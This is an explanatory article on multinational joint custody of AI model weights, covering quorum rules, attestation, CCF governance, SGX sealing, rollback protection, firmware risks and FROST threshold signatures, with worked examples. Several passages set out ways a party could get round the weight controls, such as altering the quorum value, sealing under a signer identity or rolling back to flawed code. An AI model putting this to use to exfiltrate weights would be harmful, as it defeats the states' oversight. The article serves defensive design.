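# Consensus approval of software updates to a multinational AI weight-control system

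## What is a multinational weight-control system, and why does it matter who can update it?

A multinational weight-control system is a proposed arrangement in which several states jointly hold the weights of a trained AI model, and computers release the weights for use only when enough of those states agree. Weights are the numbers, produced by training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a usable copy of them can run, retrain and copy the model. Nobody appears to have built such a system, so the evidence on how one could work comes from proposals for AI hardware, institutions that already share computing, and software projects in which several people sign each release.

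One reason for joint custody is that partners in an expensive project may not fully trust each other. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note from a research organisation, sketches a project in which nine founding states develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. Half the data centres would be in the United States, and the other founders would have to worry that the US government might take them over once the AGI existed. The note therefore proposes encrypting the weights, giving each founder a part, and allowing decryption only if two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine) agree.

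Rivals might want something similar. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a leading state letting another state run its model on protected chips. The recipient gets private access that the developer cannot revoke, and the developer knows that the recipient cannot pass the model on or remove its safeguards.

### The parts of the system

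Any version of the system needs four parts. Encrypted storage holds the weights, so a stolen disk is useless without the key. Protected hardware decrypts the weights and runs the model without exposing them to whoever owns the building. Enforcement software checks whether a request satisfies the policy, which is the agreed rule on when and how anyone may use the weights. Each member, a state or bloc with a vote, keeps a secret signing key for approving requests.

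Protected hardware is already on the market. Nvidia's H100 AI chip has a trusted execution environment, which Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes as a sealed-off part of a processor that shields code and data from the operating system and even from the machine's owner. Petrie and colleagues propose a sturdier design called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. It puts the AI chip and a second, smaller "guarantee processor" inside one tamper-proof enclosure. All traffic to and from the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, and any attempt to open the enclosure wipes the secrets inside.

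Members in distant capitals also need to know what software is running on that hardware, which they can check with standard tools. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same hash. A digital signature is a number that a member computes from a file's hash and the member's own secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that file. A machine's measurement is the hash of the code it has loaded. In remote attestation, the hardware signs the measurement with a key that dates from the chip's manufacture and sends the result to a distant party, who can then tell which version is running.

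A member cannot learn what the code does from a measurement alone. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into the program that the machine runs. Two people who compile the same source often get slightly different files, and so different hashes, because the compiler has recorded the time or the name of a folder. A reproducible build removes these differences, so the same source gives the same program, bit for bit, whoever compiles it. A member can then read the source, compile it at home, and check whether the hash of the result matches the measurement from the data centre. If it does, the machine is running the code that the member read.

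That conclusion depends on the hardware being secure. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a 2026 survey of cryptography and AI, notes that trusted execution environments require trust in the manufacturer. Researchers repeatedly broke the protections of Intel's SGX, an early and much-studied example, and Ansari calls its record cautionary for that reason.

### Seven members, five consents

Suppose seven members share a set of weights, with one key and one vote each, and their policy requires five of them to consent to any use. If two refuse, the other five can still release the weights, so blocking a release takes at least three members. In general, under a quorum of k of n, a blocking group needs at least n−k+1 members, here 7−5+1 = 3.

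| Consents required (k of 7) | Smallest blocking group | What the rule amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | Any member can release the weights alone |
| 4 | 4 | Bare majority |
| 5 | 3 | The policy in the example |
| 6 | 2 | Any two members can block |
| 7 | 1 | Every member has a veto |

The first two columns always add up to eight (n+1), so each step that makes misuse harder makes obstruction easier by the same amount. Only consents count, so a member whose network is down, or whose government has just fallen, has the same effect as one that refuses. Any two groups of five drawn from seven share at least three members (5+5−7), so two camps cannot approve contradictory requests unless at least three members sign both.

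### The five is a value in a program

The enforcement software contains a rule that, in effect, releases the decryption key if there are at least five valid approvals. A party that can install new code can change the five to a one, sign its own request and receive the weights, even though the treaty still requires five of seven approvals. It doesn't need to break the encryption, because the enforcement software has legitimate access to the key and the party now controls that software.

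Less obvious edits would also work. The intruder could replace five of the public keys on the members' list with their own, or change the code to count one signature five times. They could also leave the voting rule alone and make the code write the decrypted weights to a disk. A member that checked only whether the required number of signatures was still 5 would miss all of these edits.

The number of shares needed to unlock the weights could be enforced by mathematics instead of by a program. A footnote to the Forethought proposal suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, which splits a key into n shares so that any k of them can rebuild it and fewer than k reveal nothing about it. The key is one point on a curve, and each share is another. For k = 5, the curve is a polynomial of degree four, which any five points determine, while four shares leave every value of the key equally possible. The need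 for five shares follows from algebra, and a software update cannot supply a missing one.

This helps, but only until the members first use the model. To run it, a machine has to reconstruct the key from the shares and hold the weights in readable form, and whatever code is running there can keep a copy. An intruder who controls that code then needs no further consent from anyone. Members could in principle compute on the model without ever assembling the key, but according to the 2026 survey, such methods cost several orders of magnitude more than trusted hardware. So members who contribute shares still need to know which code will receive them and who was able to change it.

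### Four ways to change the software

The update channel is any route by which someone can change how the enforcement software behaves. There are at least four, and they differ in what a watchful member would notice.

Source code changes are the most visible kind. They have no effect until somebody compiles and installs the result, so members who read the source can see them before then.

Someone could instead replace the compiled program with one that does not match the published source. Reading the source would not reveal this, so the members would have to compare the machine's measurement with a hash they had computed themselves.

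Configuration is easier to overlook. Programmers often keep values such as the 5, or the list of members' public keys, in a separate settings file so that an operator can change them without recompiling the program. If the measurement covers the program but not the settings file, changing the 5 to a 1 leaves the measurement the same, and remote attestation still confirms the approved version.

Firmware is the built-in software that starts a device and runs beneath all its other software. Because it has control before the enforcement software loads, altered firmware may be able to read that software's memory or report a false measurement, unless the hardware checks the firmware too. Many devices do this check. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains that under Secure Boot, a device runs only firmware signed by its manufacturer, whereas anyone with access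 can easily modify ordinary software. This prevents outsiders from running altered firmware, but it also gives the manufacturer a power that the treaty doesn't mention. If seven states ran their system on commercial chips, the manufacturer could change the firmware beneath their voting rule without their approval, and any government able to compel the manufacturer could force such a change.

Forbidding updates would close all four routes, but it would also leave every undiscovered flaw in place permanently, and the history of SGX suggests that there would be some. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, by contrast, the guarantee processor could be set to block the chip unless it received a firmware update at regular intervals, such as every three months. Anyone from the chip's owner to "a quorum of states" could hold the power to set and update the rules. A group that can withhold updates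 under this scheme can also halt the system.

A legal text can leave the same gap as a program. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a version of the same note, includes a draft treaty with a list of major decisions that need two-thirds of the votes. The list includes deploying a model, releasing its weights and amending the treaty, but not changing the software that guards the weights. All other decisions need only a simple majority, and the United States would hold 52% of the votes. It could therefore approve a software update alone, unless the entry on "enforcement" were read to cover updates. Yet the note's reason for encrypting the weights is that the United States might defect. This is probably an oversight in an early sketch, and an easy one to make because an update looks like maintenance.

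### What exists in December 2026

The component technologies are at very different stages of development. Ansari rates twenty hardware mechanisms for governing AI on a scale from currently deployable to speculative. The mechanism most similar to joint weight control would let a large training run start only after all the required parties had approved it with cryptographic signatures. Ansari rates this mechanism speculative. No prototype exists, and the open questions include how to manage the keys, who chooses the signatories and what happens when one of them does not respond. The ratings are one researcher's reading of the literature, and Ansari took the more conservative view wherever sources disagreed.

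Hardware built specifically to guard weights is also still a plan. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what the field should work on, and designing and building a tamper-proof "secure weight module" came eighth in importance. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant of FlexHEG is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security. International use would add further requirements, and Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, call for an open design and continuous oversight of the factories. If two blocs distrust each other too much to share a design, each could supply its own security processor, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed.

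Some parts of such an arrangement would be easier for states to verify than others. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that agreements to pool AI resources are verifiable today, because shared institutions normally show their members enough to rule out misuse. Rules about what data centres compute are not yet verifiable, in their view, but could be after five years of serious effort. A weight-control system involves both kinds of agreement. States could set up the joint institution now, but proving to seven governments that every machine runs a particular version of the enforcement software is a problem of the second, harder kind. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that trusted execution environments could restrict a machine to code that both sides had approved, but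 doubt that existing AI chips would withstand a well-resourced state.

The literature on international agreements has paid little attention to updates. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the controls in eight proposals into categories such as on-site inspection, licensing and approval before training. Four of the proposals include kill switches, but none of the categories covers who may change the controls' software. Aarne and Petrie are an exception, with an appendix on rules that members can update.

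Governments have agreed to much less than a multinational weight-control system. In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November their presidents agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how this would work. Neither agreement sets up joint custody of a model. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require checks on the location of exported AI chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) described it in November as one of three chip-security bills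 that might go into the annual defence act. The bill is a national export control and does not address who may use a model.

The closest working practice may come from institutions that train AI models together without pooling their data. Each institution has to run other people's code alongside its own sensitive records. *From Pilots to Production* (2026), which draws lessons from such collaborations, favours a scheme in which publishers and independent reviewers sign each application, a hub distributes it with the signatures attached, and every site decides which reviewers it trusts. This spreads the work of review and avoids a single gatekeeper, but it also lets one site accept a version that another rejects. That would be unsafe for jointly held weights, because a single machine running a version that the others had rejected would be enough to let the weights out.

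## How can a machine refuse code that too few members have approved?

A system can enforce the members' approval when someone installs new code, or later, before releasing the key to the weights. In the first approach, the device counts the members' signatures on the new file and rejects the file if there are too few. In the second, an operator can install any code, but only a version that the members have voted to trust can receive the key. A proposal for AI chips gives the clearest account of signature counting, and the fullest example of controlled key release is a Microsoft framework that organisations already use to compute on shared data.

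### Counting signatures at installation

Consumer devices typically check the signature on an update before they install it, but they look for only one signature, the manufacturer's. Petrie and Aarne, in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, would require signatures from k of n parties instead, and they give a short program that counts them. The guarantee processor, FlexHEG's small security chip, would run the program on every update it received. The program needs the new firmware file, the signatures with the name of each signer, a table of authorised signers with their public keys, and the number k. With seven members and k = 5, it works as follows:

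1. Compute the file's hash with SHA-256, a standard hash function.
2. Take the next signature and look up its signer in the table. If the signer is not there, skip the signature.
3. If the program has already counted a valid signature from that signer, skip this one too.
4. Check the signature against the hash with that member's public key. If it is valid, add the member to the set of valid signers.
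5. Accept the update as soon as the set has five members. If the signatures run out first, reject it.

Step 3 stops one member from signing five times. A member enters the set only after step 4, so an attacker cannot use up a member's place by sending a false signature in its name. If anyone alters the file after the members have signed, all five signatures fail.

The result can be trusted only if the table and the value of k are correct, so the device has to keep both in memory that only an approved update can change. The program compares names rather than keys, so if the table listed one public key under two names, whoever held that key would count twice. The signatures cover only the file, so they never expire, which matters for rollback (below).

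An attacker with physical access to the chip can try to bypass the check. Petrie and Aarne describe attacks that disturb a chip's voltage just as it verifies a signature, so that an invalid signature passes. Designers can make this harder by having the chip repeat the check, and FlexHEG's enclosure is a further barrier.

A device that checked signatures only at installation would also miss later changes to the stored file. *Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that is meant to block dangerous commands from an AI and that verifies its own software at start-up. A security chip checks the boot loader, the operating system and the enforcement program in turn, and only validly signed modules run. The rules are signed on one offline terminal and the program that applies them on another. A joint weight-control system could use the same separation to require different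 approvals for its rules and its enforcement software.

### Releasing the key only to approved code

The Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) is open-source software for organisations that want to compute on shared data without fully trusting one another or the cloud company that hosts the machines. Howard, Alder and colleagues describe its design in *Confidential Consortium Framework* (2023) and report that Microsoft runs commercial services on it.

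In the Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), operators run a group of machines, called nodes, each with a trusted execution environment. The members of the consortium vote on how the service works. The nodes keep copies of a ledger, a record they can only add to, and encrypt its private entries with a key called the ledger secret. They share this secret among themselves, and the operators cannot access it. A weight-control system could store the key to the weights as a private entry. It would also need its own check on the GPU servers that receive the key, because CCF's rules on approved code cover only the nodes.

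The voting rule is a program, which CCF calls the constitution. Microsoft's *Governance* describes its three functions: validate() checks that a proposal is well formed, resolve() decides from the votes whether it passes, and apply() carries it out. By default, a proposal passes once more than half of the members have voted for it. That is three votes out of four in the document's example, and would be four out of seven here. A consortium with a five-of-seven policy would have to change the default, or four members could approve code that did not follow the policy. CCF allows the change because resolve() can set a different threshold for each kind of action.

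Suppose the members want to replace version A of the enforcement software with version B, and their constitution requires five votes. One member submits a signed proposal to add B's measurement to the approved code. The members then send signed ballots, which are small programs that read the proposal and return true or false, so a member can attach conditions to its vote. One sample ballot in Microsoft's *Proposing and Voting for a Proposal* approves a certificate renewal only if the new certificate lasts no more than 365 days. Each time a ballot arrives, CCF reruns all the ballots on the current state of the service and passes the results to resolve(). In the documentation's example with three members, the votes are yes, no and yes, in that order, and the proposal takes effect immediately after the third.

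Once B has five votes, apply() adds B's measurement to a table of code versions that may join the service. Operators can then start new machines that run B. Each machine produces an attestation report, and the service checks whether the measurement in the report is in the table. The existing nodes share the ledger secret with the machine only if it is. An operator can still start a machine with unapproved code, but that machine never receives the secret, so it cannot decrypt anything. According to Microsoft's *Common Governance Operations*, members must also vote to accept each new node.

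The members then have to remove the old version from the approved list. Microsoft's *Code Upgrade* gives the example of a service with three nodes running the old code. The operators add three nodes running the new code and retire the old ones one at a time, after which a further proposal can remove the old version from the list. Until the members pass that proposal, machines running the old version can still join.

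A machine that already has the ledger secret keeps it after A is removed from the list. Once the old nodes have gone, the members can vote to replace the secret, and CCF encrypts all later entries with the new one. This limits the damage for a bank, whose records keep changing, but does much less for weights, which stay the same. If version A was flawed and has already copied the weights to another computer, changing the key cannot make them secret again.

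The measurement also doesn't cover everything in the service. The constitution and any JavaScript application are stored in the ledger, and members can change them by vote without installing new code on the nodes. So the voting rule, like the number in a separate settings file, can change without changing the measurement. CCF requires a vote for such a change and records it, signed and unencrypted, in the ledger. A member therefore has to read the ledger as well as check the measurement.

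Recovery from a major failure needs separate protection. If most of the nodes fail at once, operators can restart the service from a saved copy of the ledger. Microsoft's *5.x to 6.0 Migration Guide* notes that a node started in recovery mode fills in the list of acceptable code from its own environment, so the members' earlier vote on code does not constrain it. At this point, key shares protect the data. CCF splits the key that unlocks the ledger secret into shares and encrypts one for each member. The number of shares needed to rebuild the key is called the recovery threshold. Each member therefore needs to check what the recovery node is running before sending its share.

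The recovery threshold also has to be at least as high as the policy's quorum. Members who pooled enough shares could decrypt a copy of the ledger on an ordinary computer without running approved code. The threshold defaults to the initial number of members, but the members can later vote to lower it, even to one.

### Tying secrets to a version or to a signer

In CCF, the members approve an exact measurement of the code. Many systems instead trust any code that a particular party has signed, which can let that party override the members' vote.

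Intel's SGX can tie stored data to an exact version of a program or to the authority that signed it. SGX calls a protected program an enclave and gives it two identities. MRENCLAVE is the enclave's measurement, so it changes with every version. MRSIGNER identifies the signing authority and, as Intel explains, is the same for everything that authority signs. An enclave can "seal" data, which means encrypting it for storage with a key that the processor derives from one of the two identities. Only an identical enclave can open data sealed to MRENCLAVE. According to Intel's *Video Series*, later versions can also open data sealed to MRSIGNER, and so can a different application from the same vendor on the same machine.

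Suppose five of seven members approve version A, a contractor signs it, and A seals the weights' decryption key under MRSIGNER. The contractor then writes a version B that sends the weights elsewhere, signs it with the same key, and persuades an operator to load it on the same machine. The processor derives the same sealing key for B, so B can read the weights even though no member has voted for it. If A had used MRENCLAVE, the processor would have derived a different sealing key for B, and B could not have recovered the decryption key.

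The stricter option also locks out legitimate updates, so someone has to move the secrets from the old version to the new one before the old one is removed. CCF does this by letting running nodes share the ledger secret with newly approved ones. A system that spans several data centres needs such a transfer anyway, because data sealed on one computer cannot be opened on another.

Remote attestation involves the same choice. A sample policy from Microsoft accepts any SGX enclave from a given signer if its debugging mode is off. A second sample handles a change of signing key by accepting both the old and new keys for a while, during which either key alone can admit new code. Trusting a signer would be safer if the members held the signing key jointly, so that at least five of the seven had to act together to use it (a threshold signature, which the next section explains).

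CCF mixes the two approaches when it runs on AMD processors in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Members approve the exact hash of a security policy for the container, the package that holds the application. For the utility virtual machine, a layer that launches the container, Microsoft's *AMD SEV-SNP* says a new node needs only an endorsement from the same issuer as before, so the issuer can release a new version without a vote. Microsoft's *Built-in Maps* recommends this arrangement for "improved serviceability", since members need not vote on every patch. CCF also lets members list exact measurements, and governments that distrust the issuer would have good reason to accept the extra work.

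### Two services that register measurements through several signers

Some commercial services already have signers vote on which code may receive keys. Phala's dstack runs programs in trusted execution environments and keeps its list of approved measurements in a smart contract, a program on a public blockchain that anyone can inspect. Under Phala's *Governance Operations*, one signer proposes a change to the list, enough others sign it (three of five, in its example), and a signer executes it after a fixed delay. The delay is typically 24 to 72 hours in production, and anyone can examine the change during that time.

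Nobody can skip the delay, even to remove a measurement that has proved unsafe. Phala allows no exceptions in order to prevent covert changes, but a version known to leak secrets could then keep its access to keys for up to three days, long enough to copy a model's weights. A weight-control system could delay additions to the list and let removals take effect at once, although a group that can remove versions instantly can also shut the system down.

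Lit Protocol, which uses Phala's key-management contracts, has different upgrade rules. According to its *Upgrade Governance*, a new version needs both approval by two of four signers and a separate deployment. If an operator deploys a version without approval, it starts but gets no keys. There is no delay after the signers approve.

Lit Protocol states that no single party can change the code, yet its documentation describes all four signing keys as "Lit-controlled". The arrangement protects customers against a dishonest employee or a stolen key, but not against the organisation itself or a government that can compel it. Protection against those threats depends on how many independent parties control the keys, because seven signatures from seven agencies of one state would have the same weakness.

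### Preventing a return to an older version

Lit Protocol leaves old versions on its approved list until the signers remove them, so an operator can go back to an earlier release without a vote. This is useful when a new release breaks, but dangerous when the earlier release has a security flaw.

The FlexHEG counting program, as written, has the same problem. Suppose version 20 of the enforcement software has a flaw that lets an operator read the weights. Five members sign version 21, which fixes the flaw, and every machine installs it. An operator who kept a copy of version 20 still has a file with five genuine signatures, and the counting program would accept it.

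Rollback protection closes this gap. In the form that Petrie and Aarne describe, a device keeps a version number in secure memory and runs only firmware with a higher number. The file that the members sign has to include its version number, because otherwise the operator could relabel version 20 as version 22. If version 21 turns out to be faulty, the members can't simply reinstall an earlier release either. They have to give the old code a new number and collect five new signatures.

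The stored number cannot make an operator install the repair. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest that the chip should stop unless it regularly receives a licence stating the lowest version that may run. An operator could then ignore an update only until the current licence expired. Shorter licences bring updates into force sooner but make more work for operators. The licences can arrive by any route, so chips without an internet connection can use them.

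An operator might also restore an old copy of the list of approved measurements, from before the members removed version 20. This would work if a node trusted whatever was on its disk. SGX once offered counters that could reveal such a substitution, but they are now deprecated. CCF does not need them, as Howard and colleagues explain, because a node that crashes is not allowed to resume from its own disk. It has to rejoin under a new identity and get the current ledger through the other nodes. To restart the whole service from an old copy, an operator would need the recovery procedure, which requires members to supply their key shares. The service's identity would also change, so users could see that a recovery had taken place.

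### The manufacturer's signature underneath

All of these checks run on processors that contain their own software, which the members do not sign. This includes microcode, which controls how a processor carries out its instructions. AMD's server chips also have a separate secure processor that handles attestation and has its own firmware. enclaive's *TCB Versioning* lists the microcode and this firmware among the components that AMD can upgrade and users have to trust. *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* (2024) found a design weakness involving the secure processor's firmware and showed that attackers could use it to compromise the attestation reports on which members rely.

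GPU firmware matters even more, because the decrypted weights sit in the GPU's memory. Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small processors on each GPU, and Petrie and Aarne cite a description of one that has "full access to everything in the GPU", including the memory controllers. Whoever can replace that processor's firmware can probably read the weights, and Secure Boot still lets the manufacturer replace it.

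The rule then becomes "five of seven members, or the manufacturer", and even all seven members together cannot block the manufacturer by refusing to sign. Nvidia, AMD and Intel are all American, so if the United States were one of the seven, it might be able to act alone despite having only one vote under the treaty. The manufacturer can also withhold a security fix, and members cannot write and sign their own.

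Existing tools give members some say over which firmware they accept. *CoRIM-SEV* (2024), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, explains that AMD can derive the key for signing attestation reports from a secret in the chip and the firmware's patch level, so a verifier can tell an old patch level from a new one. Since version 6.0, CCF members have been able to vote on a minimum firmware and microcode version for each processor model. Intel likewise lets the party checking a machine set its own minimum. The Linux kernel's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation* describes a command that the host machine can use to stop AMD firmware from returning to an earlier committed version.

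These tools reject old firmware, but they do not stop the manufacturer from issuing harmful new firmware, which would have a higher version number and pass. CCF's minimum consists of four version numbers, and a version number, unlike a hash, does not identify the contents of a file. The members' control therefore gets weaker towards the hardware, as CCF's rules for AMD processors in Azure show:

| Layer | Who can approve a new version | What the members' rules check |
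|---|---|---|
| Application container | The members, by vote | Exact hash of its security policy |
| Voting rules and JavaScript code | The members, by vote | Signed entries in the ledger |
| Utility virtual machine | Its issuer | The issuer's identity and a security version number |
| Processor firmware and microcode | The manufacturer | Minimum version numbers |

One remedy is to put a chip that the members control between the GPU and the outside world, as FlexHEG does with its guarantee processor, which can also encrypt outgoing data. Harmful GPU firmware could still read the weights, but it would have to get them past a chip that accepts only updates signed by five members. Petrie and Aarne think a modified network card could do this job, because companies other than the GPU's maker can supply one. They note that Amazon is already fitting its own network cards to Nvidia systems. Data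 can also leave a server by other routes, which the enclosure would have to block.

The manufacturer of the members' chip could also be dishonest. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the chip's design and comparing it with physical scans of randomly chosen chips. They would also consider using guarantee processors from three makers. All three processors would run the same instructions, and a two-thirds vote would settle any disagreement. A single dishonest maker could not then change the result, but they warn that extra processors may give a saboteur more ways to disable the chip.

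*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes controls in the chip's hardware, below the firmware. Thousands of small circuits spread across each AI chip would each block some essential operation unless they had recently received a signed licence. The public keys for checking licences are built into the circuits, so no update can replace them. Several parties could jointly hold the matching secret keys. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, and 10,000 circuits would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100. The chip would contain several independently designed types of circuit, so that one flaw could not disable them all.

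These circuits control whether a chip may run, but not which firmware it runs. Members who discovered a suspicious firmware change could stop the chip by refusing further licences, but by then the firmware might already have copied the weights. Petrie leaves licences for specific models or workloads to future work. The design is mainly meant to resist a well-funded group outside government, and Petrie treats a state with physical access to the chips as the more ambitious case. That second case is the one that matters when the data centre is on a member's territory.

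None of this will be available soon. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantee hardware would replace existing ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. Adding parts to existing machines could take two to four years if integration proved easy. Permanent keys would also be a problem for a state that joined the agreement later or lost control of its signing key, because it could not put a new key into chips already made.

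## Should members sign an update separately or produce one signature together?

Petrie and Aarne's counting program accepts an update once it has found valid signatures from five different members, which together form a signature list. The members could instead hold shares of a single signing key and jointly compute one signature, called a threshold signature, which the machine would check as if one person had signed. Either method can require consent from five of the seven members. The choice affects who can later see which states approved an update, what the machine has to check, and how easily the members can change signature algorithms if the present one fails.

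### Signing with parts of a key

Most threshold signatures start from Shamir's Secret Sharing. With three members and a quorum of two, the curve that hides the key is a straight line. Suppose the secret key is 7 and the line is f(x) = 7 + 3x, where the slope of 3 was picked at random. All arithmetic is modulo 11, so only the remainder after division by 11 counts. Member 1 receives f(1) = 10, member 2 receives f(2) = 13, which is 2 modulo 11, and member 3 receives f(3) = 16, which is 5 modulo 11.

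Any two members can find the key from the line through their points. Members 1 and 2 compute 2×10 − 1×2 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11. The multipliers 2 and −1, called Lagrange coefficients, depend only on which members take part. Members 1 and 3 would use 7 and 5, which give 7×10 + 5×5 = 95, also 7 modulo 11. Member 1 alone learns nothing about the key, because each of the eleven possible keys has a line that passes through member 1's point.

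Schnorr signatures let the members sign without rebuilding the private key on a computer that could copy it. Signing only requires multiplying the key by one number and adding another, and members can do both with their shares of the key. In the example, the private key is 7, so the public key is 2^7 = 128, or 13 modulo 23. Powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat after eleven steps, so the exponents follow arithmetic modulo 11. With numbers this small, anyone can find the private key by trial and error. Real systems use numbers of about 76 digits, and their security depends on this search, called the discrete logarithm problem, being infeasible.

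Members 1 and 2 sign a file as follows:

1. Each picks a random one-time number, called a nonce. Member 1 picks 4 and publishes 2^4 = 16. Member 2 picks 5 and publishes 2^5 = 32, or 9 modulo 23. The product of the two published numbers is 144, or 6.
2. A hash of this 6, the public key and the file gives a number called the challenge. Suppose it is 3.
3. Each member answers with its nonce plus challenge × coefficient × share. Member 1 gets 4 + 3×2×10 = 64, or 9 modulo 11. Member 2 gets 5 + 3×(−1)×2 = −1, or 10.
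4. Anyone can add the answers: 9 + 10 = 19, or 8. The signature is the pair (6, 8).

To check the signature, a machine computes 2^8 and 6 × 13^3 modulo 23. Both equal 3, so it accepts. A single signer who knew the key 7 and used the nonce 9 (4 + 5) would have produced the same signature, since 9 + 3×7 = 30, or 8 modulo 11. The signature therefore does not show that two members took part, or which two they were.

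### What FROST adds

The protocol above is not safe as it stands. Suppose member 1 reuses the nonce 4 for another file, whose challenge is 5. Its answer is 4 + 5×2×10 = 104, or 5 modulo 11. Anyone can subtract the earlier answer from this one to cancel the nonce, then work out that member 1's share is 10. Even with fresh nonces, an attacker who joins many signing sessions at once can choose its published numbers after seeing everyone else's, and combine the honest members' answers into a signature on a file they never approved.

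FROST is a threshold version of Schnorr signing that prevents this. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies it and represents the consensus of an internet research group, but is not an official standard. In the first round, each signer makes two nonces and publishes a commitment to each, as in step 1. In the second round, each signer multiplies one nonce by a binding factor and adds the other to get a single nonce. The factor is a hash of the file, the group's public key, all the signers' commitments and the signer's own number. Member 1's nonce of 4, for example, could come from nonces of 1 and 7 and a factor of 2, since 1 + 2×7 = 15, or 4 modulo 11. Any change to the file or to anyone's commitments changes the factor, so an attacker cannot mix answers from different sessions.

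Signers must also delete each nonce after using it. A member that restored its signing computer from a backup could accidentally reuse a nonce, so security depends on operating procedures as much as on the mathematics.

A coordinator chooses the signers, passes messages between them and adds up their responses. It never receives a secret, so a dishonest coordinator can block a signature but cannot forge one. The members can also work without a coordinator by sending all messages directly to each other. According to Connolly and colleagues, FROST stays secure even if an attacker controls the coordinator and all but one of the signers needed for a quorum, which means four members if five of seven must sign.

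FROST doesn't guarantee that a signing session will finish. All five chosen signers have to complete both rounds, and one bad answer makes the signature invalid. Each member's share has a public counterpart (for member 1, 2^10 = 1,024, or 12 modulo 23), which the coordinator can use to check that member's answer. It can then identify who sent the bad answer and start again with a different group of five. An add-on protocol called ROAST handles such failures.

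### Why no one should hand out the shares

Someone has to create the key shares. The FROST document describes a method in which a trusted dealer picks the key and gives each member a share, but it leaves the choice of method to the user. A dealer is a poor choice for states that don't trust each other, because the dealer sees the whole key and could keep a copy, then sign updates alone with signatures that look the same as joint ones.

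In *The Native-Signature Boundary in Post-Quantum Distributed Authorization*, Porechna (2026) compares ways for several parties to authorise something and gives a useful test: no participant, dealer or device may hold enough to authorise alone at any point during setup or operation. A hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for storing keys, fails this test if it holds the whole key and signs after counting the members' approvals. Attackers have found ways to misuse such devices through their ordinary commands, and in a multinational system the module would also have to be located on some country's territory.

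The members can instead generate the key together. Suppose member 1 picks the line 2 + 5x, member 2 picks 4 + x and member 3 picks 1 + 8x. Each sends every other member the value of its line at that member's number. Member 1 adds the three values at x = 1 and gets 7 + 5 + 9 = 21, or 10 modulo 11. The sum of the three lines is 7 + 14x, or 7 + 3x, so the shares are the same as before, but nobody has seen the 7. To make the public key, each member publishes 2 to the power of its own constant. The published values are 4, 16 and 2, and their product is 128, or 13 modulo 23. Practical versions also let each member check that the values it receives all lie on one curve.

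### Comparing the two methods

For states, the biggest difference is accountability. A signature list records which members approved an update, and anyone with the public keys can check it years later. If the update turns out to contain a back door, the other members know whom to ask, and if a thief used stolen keys, they know whose keys to replace. A threshold signature shows only that at least five shares were used. The coordinator knows more, but it may be dishonest or keep no records. Members could also agree to sign a separate register, but if the machines check only the threshold signature, five members could still install an update without signing the register.

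The members of a weight-control system are governments acting under a treaty, and each has a strong interest in knowing what the others have approved, although anonymity might appeal to a small state that fears retaliation for its vote.

Collusion also has longer-lasting effects under a threshold scheme. Any five members who pool their shares can rebuild the key, after which each can sign alone, and the other two would have no way of telling. Under a signature list, five colluding members can approve a bad update, but each keeps its own key, so the next update needs five signatures again.

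The main advantage of a threshold signature is that existing equipment can check it. An unmodified verifier for Ed25519, a widely used Schnorr-type signature, accepts FROST signatures. This would help with a chip whose Secure Boot accepts only one signature under one key, if the manufacturer installed the members' joint public key. Intel's SGX enclaves carry RSA signatures, for which other threshold methods exist. A signature list needs a verifier that can count signatures, such as the FlexHEG program or CCF's constitution, but the members of a new system would write that software anyway.

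A threshold signature is also smaller, but this hardly matters for software updates. An Ed25519 signature takes 64 bytes, so five take 320 bytes, and an update may be many megabytes long.

When membership changes, members using a list replace one public key in the table, and every machine has to receive the new table. Members using a threshold key can issue new shares while keeping the same public key. Suppose the three members in the example add the line 4x to their old one. The key is still 7, but the shares become 3, 10 and 6. A thief who stole member 1's old share and member 2's new one would compute 2×10 − 10 = 10, which is the wrong key. Members can therefore make a single stolen share useless by issuing new shares regularly. However, the old shares still work with each other, so if enough members secretly keep theirs, they can rebuild the key. Because no one can prove that a government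 has deleted its old share, only moving to an entirely new key removes that risk.

Weighted voting is simple with a list of signatures, because the verifier adds up the weights of the members who signed. In a threshold scheme, each member has to hold one share per vote, so the United States would need 52 of 100 shares under Forethought's draft treaty. The number of consents required, k, is also fixed when the members create a threshold key. If some decisions need five consents and others six, the members need two threshold keys, whereas with a list they can use one set of member keys for every rule.

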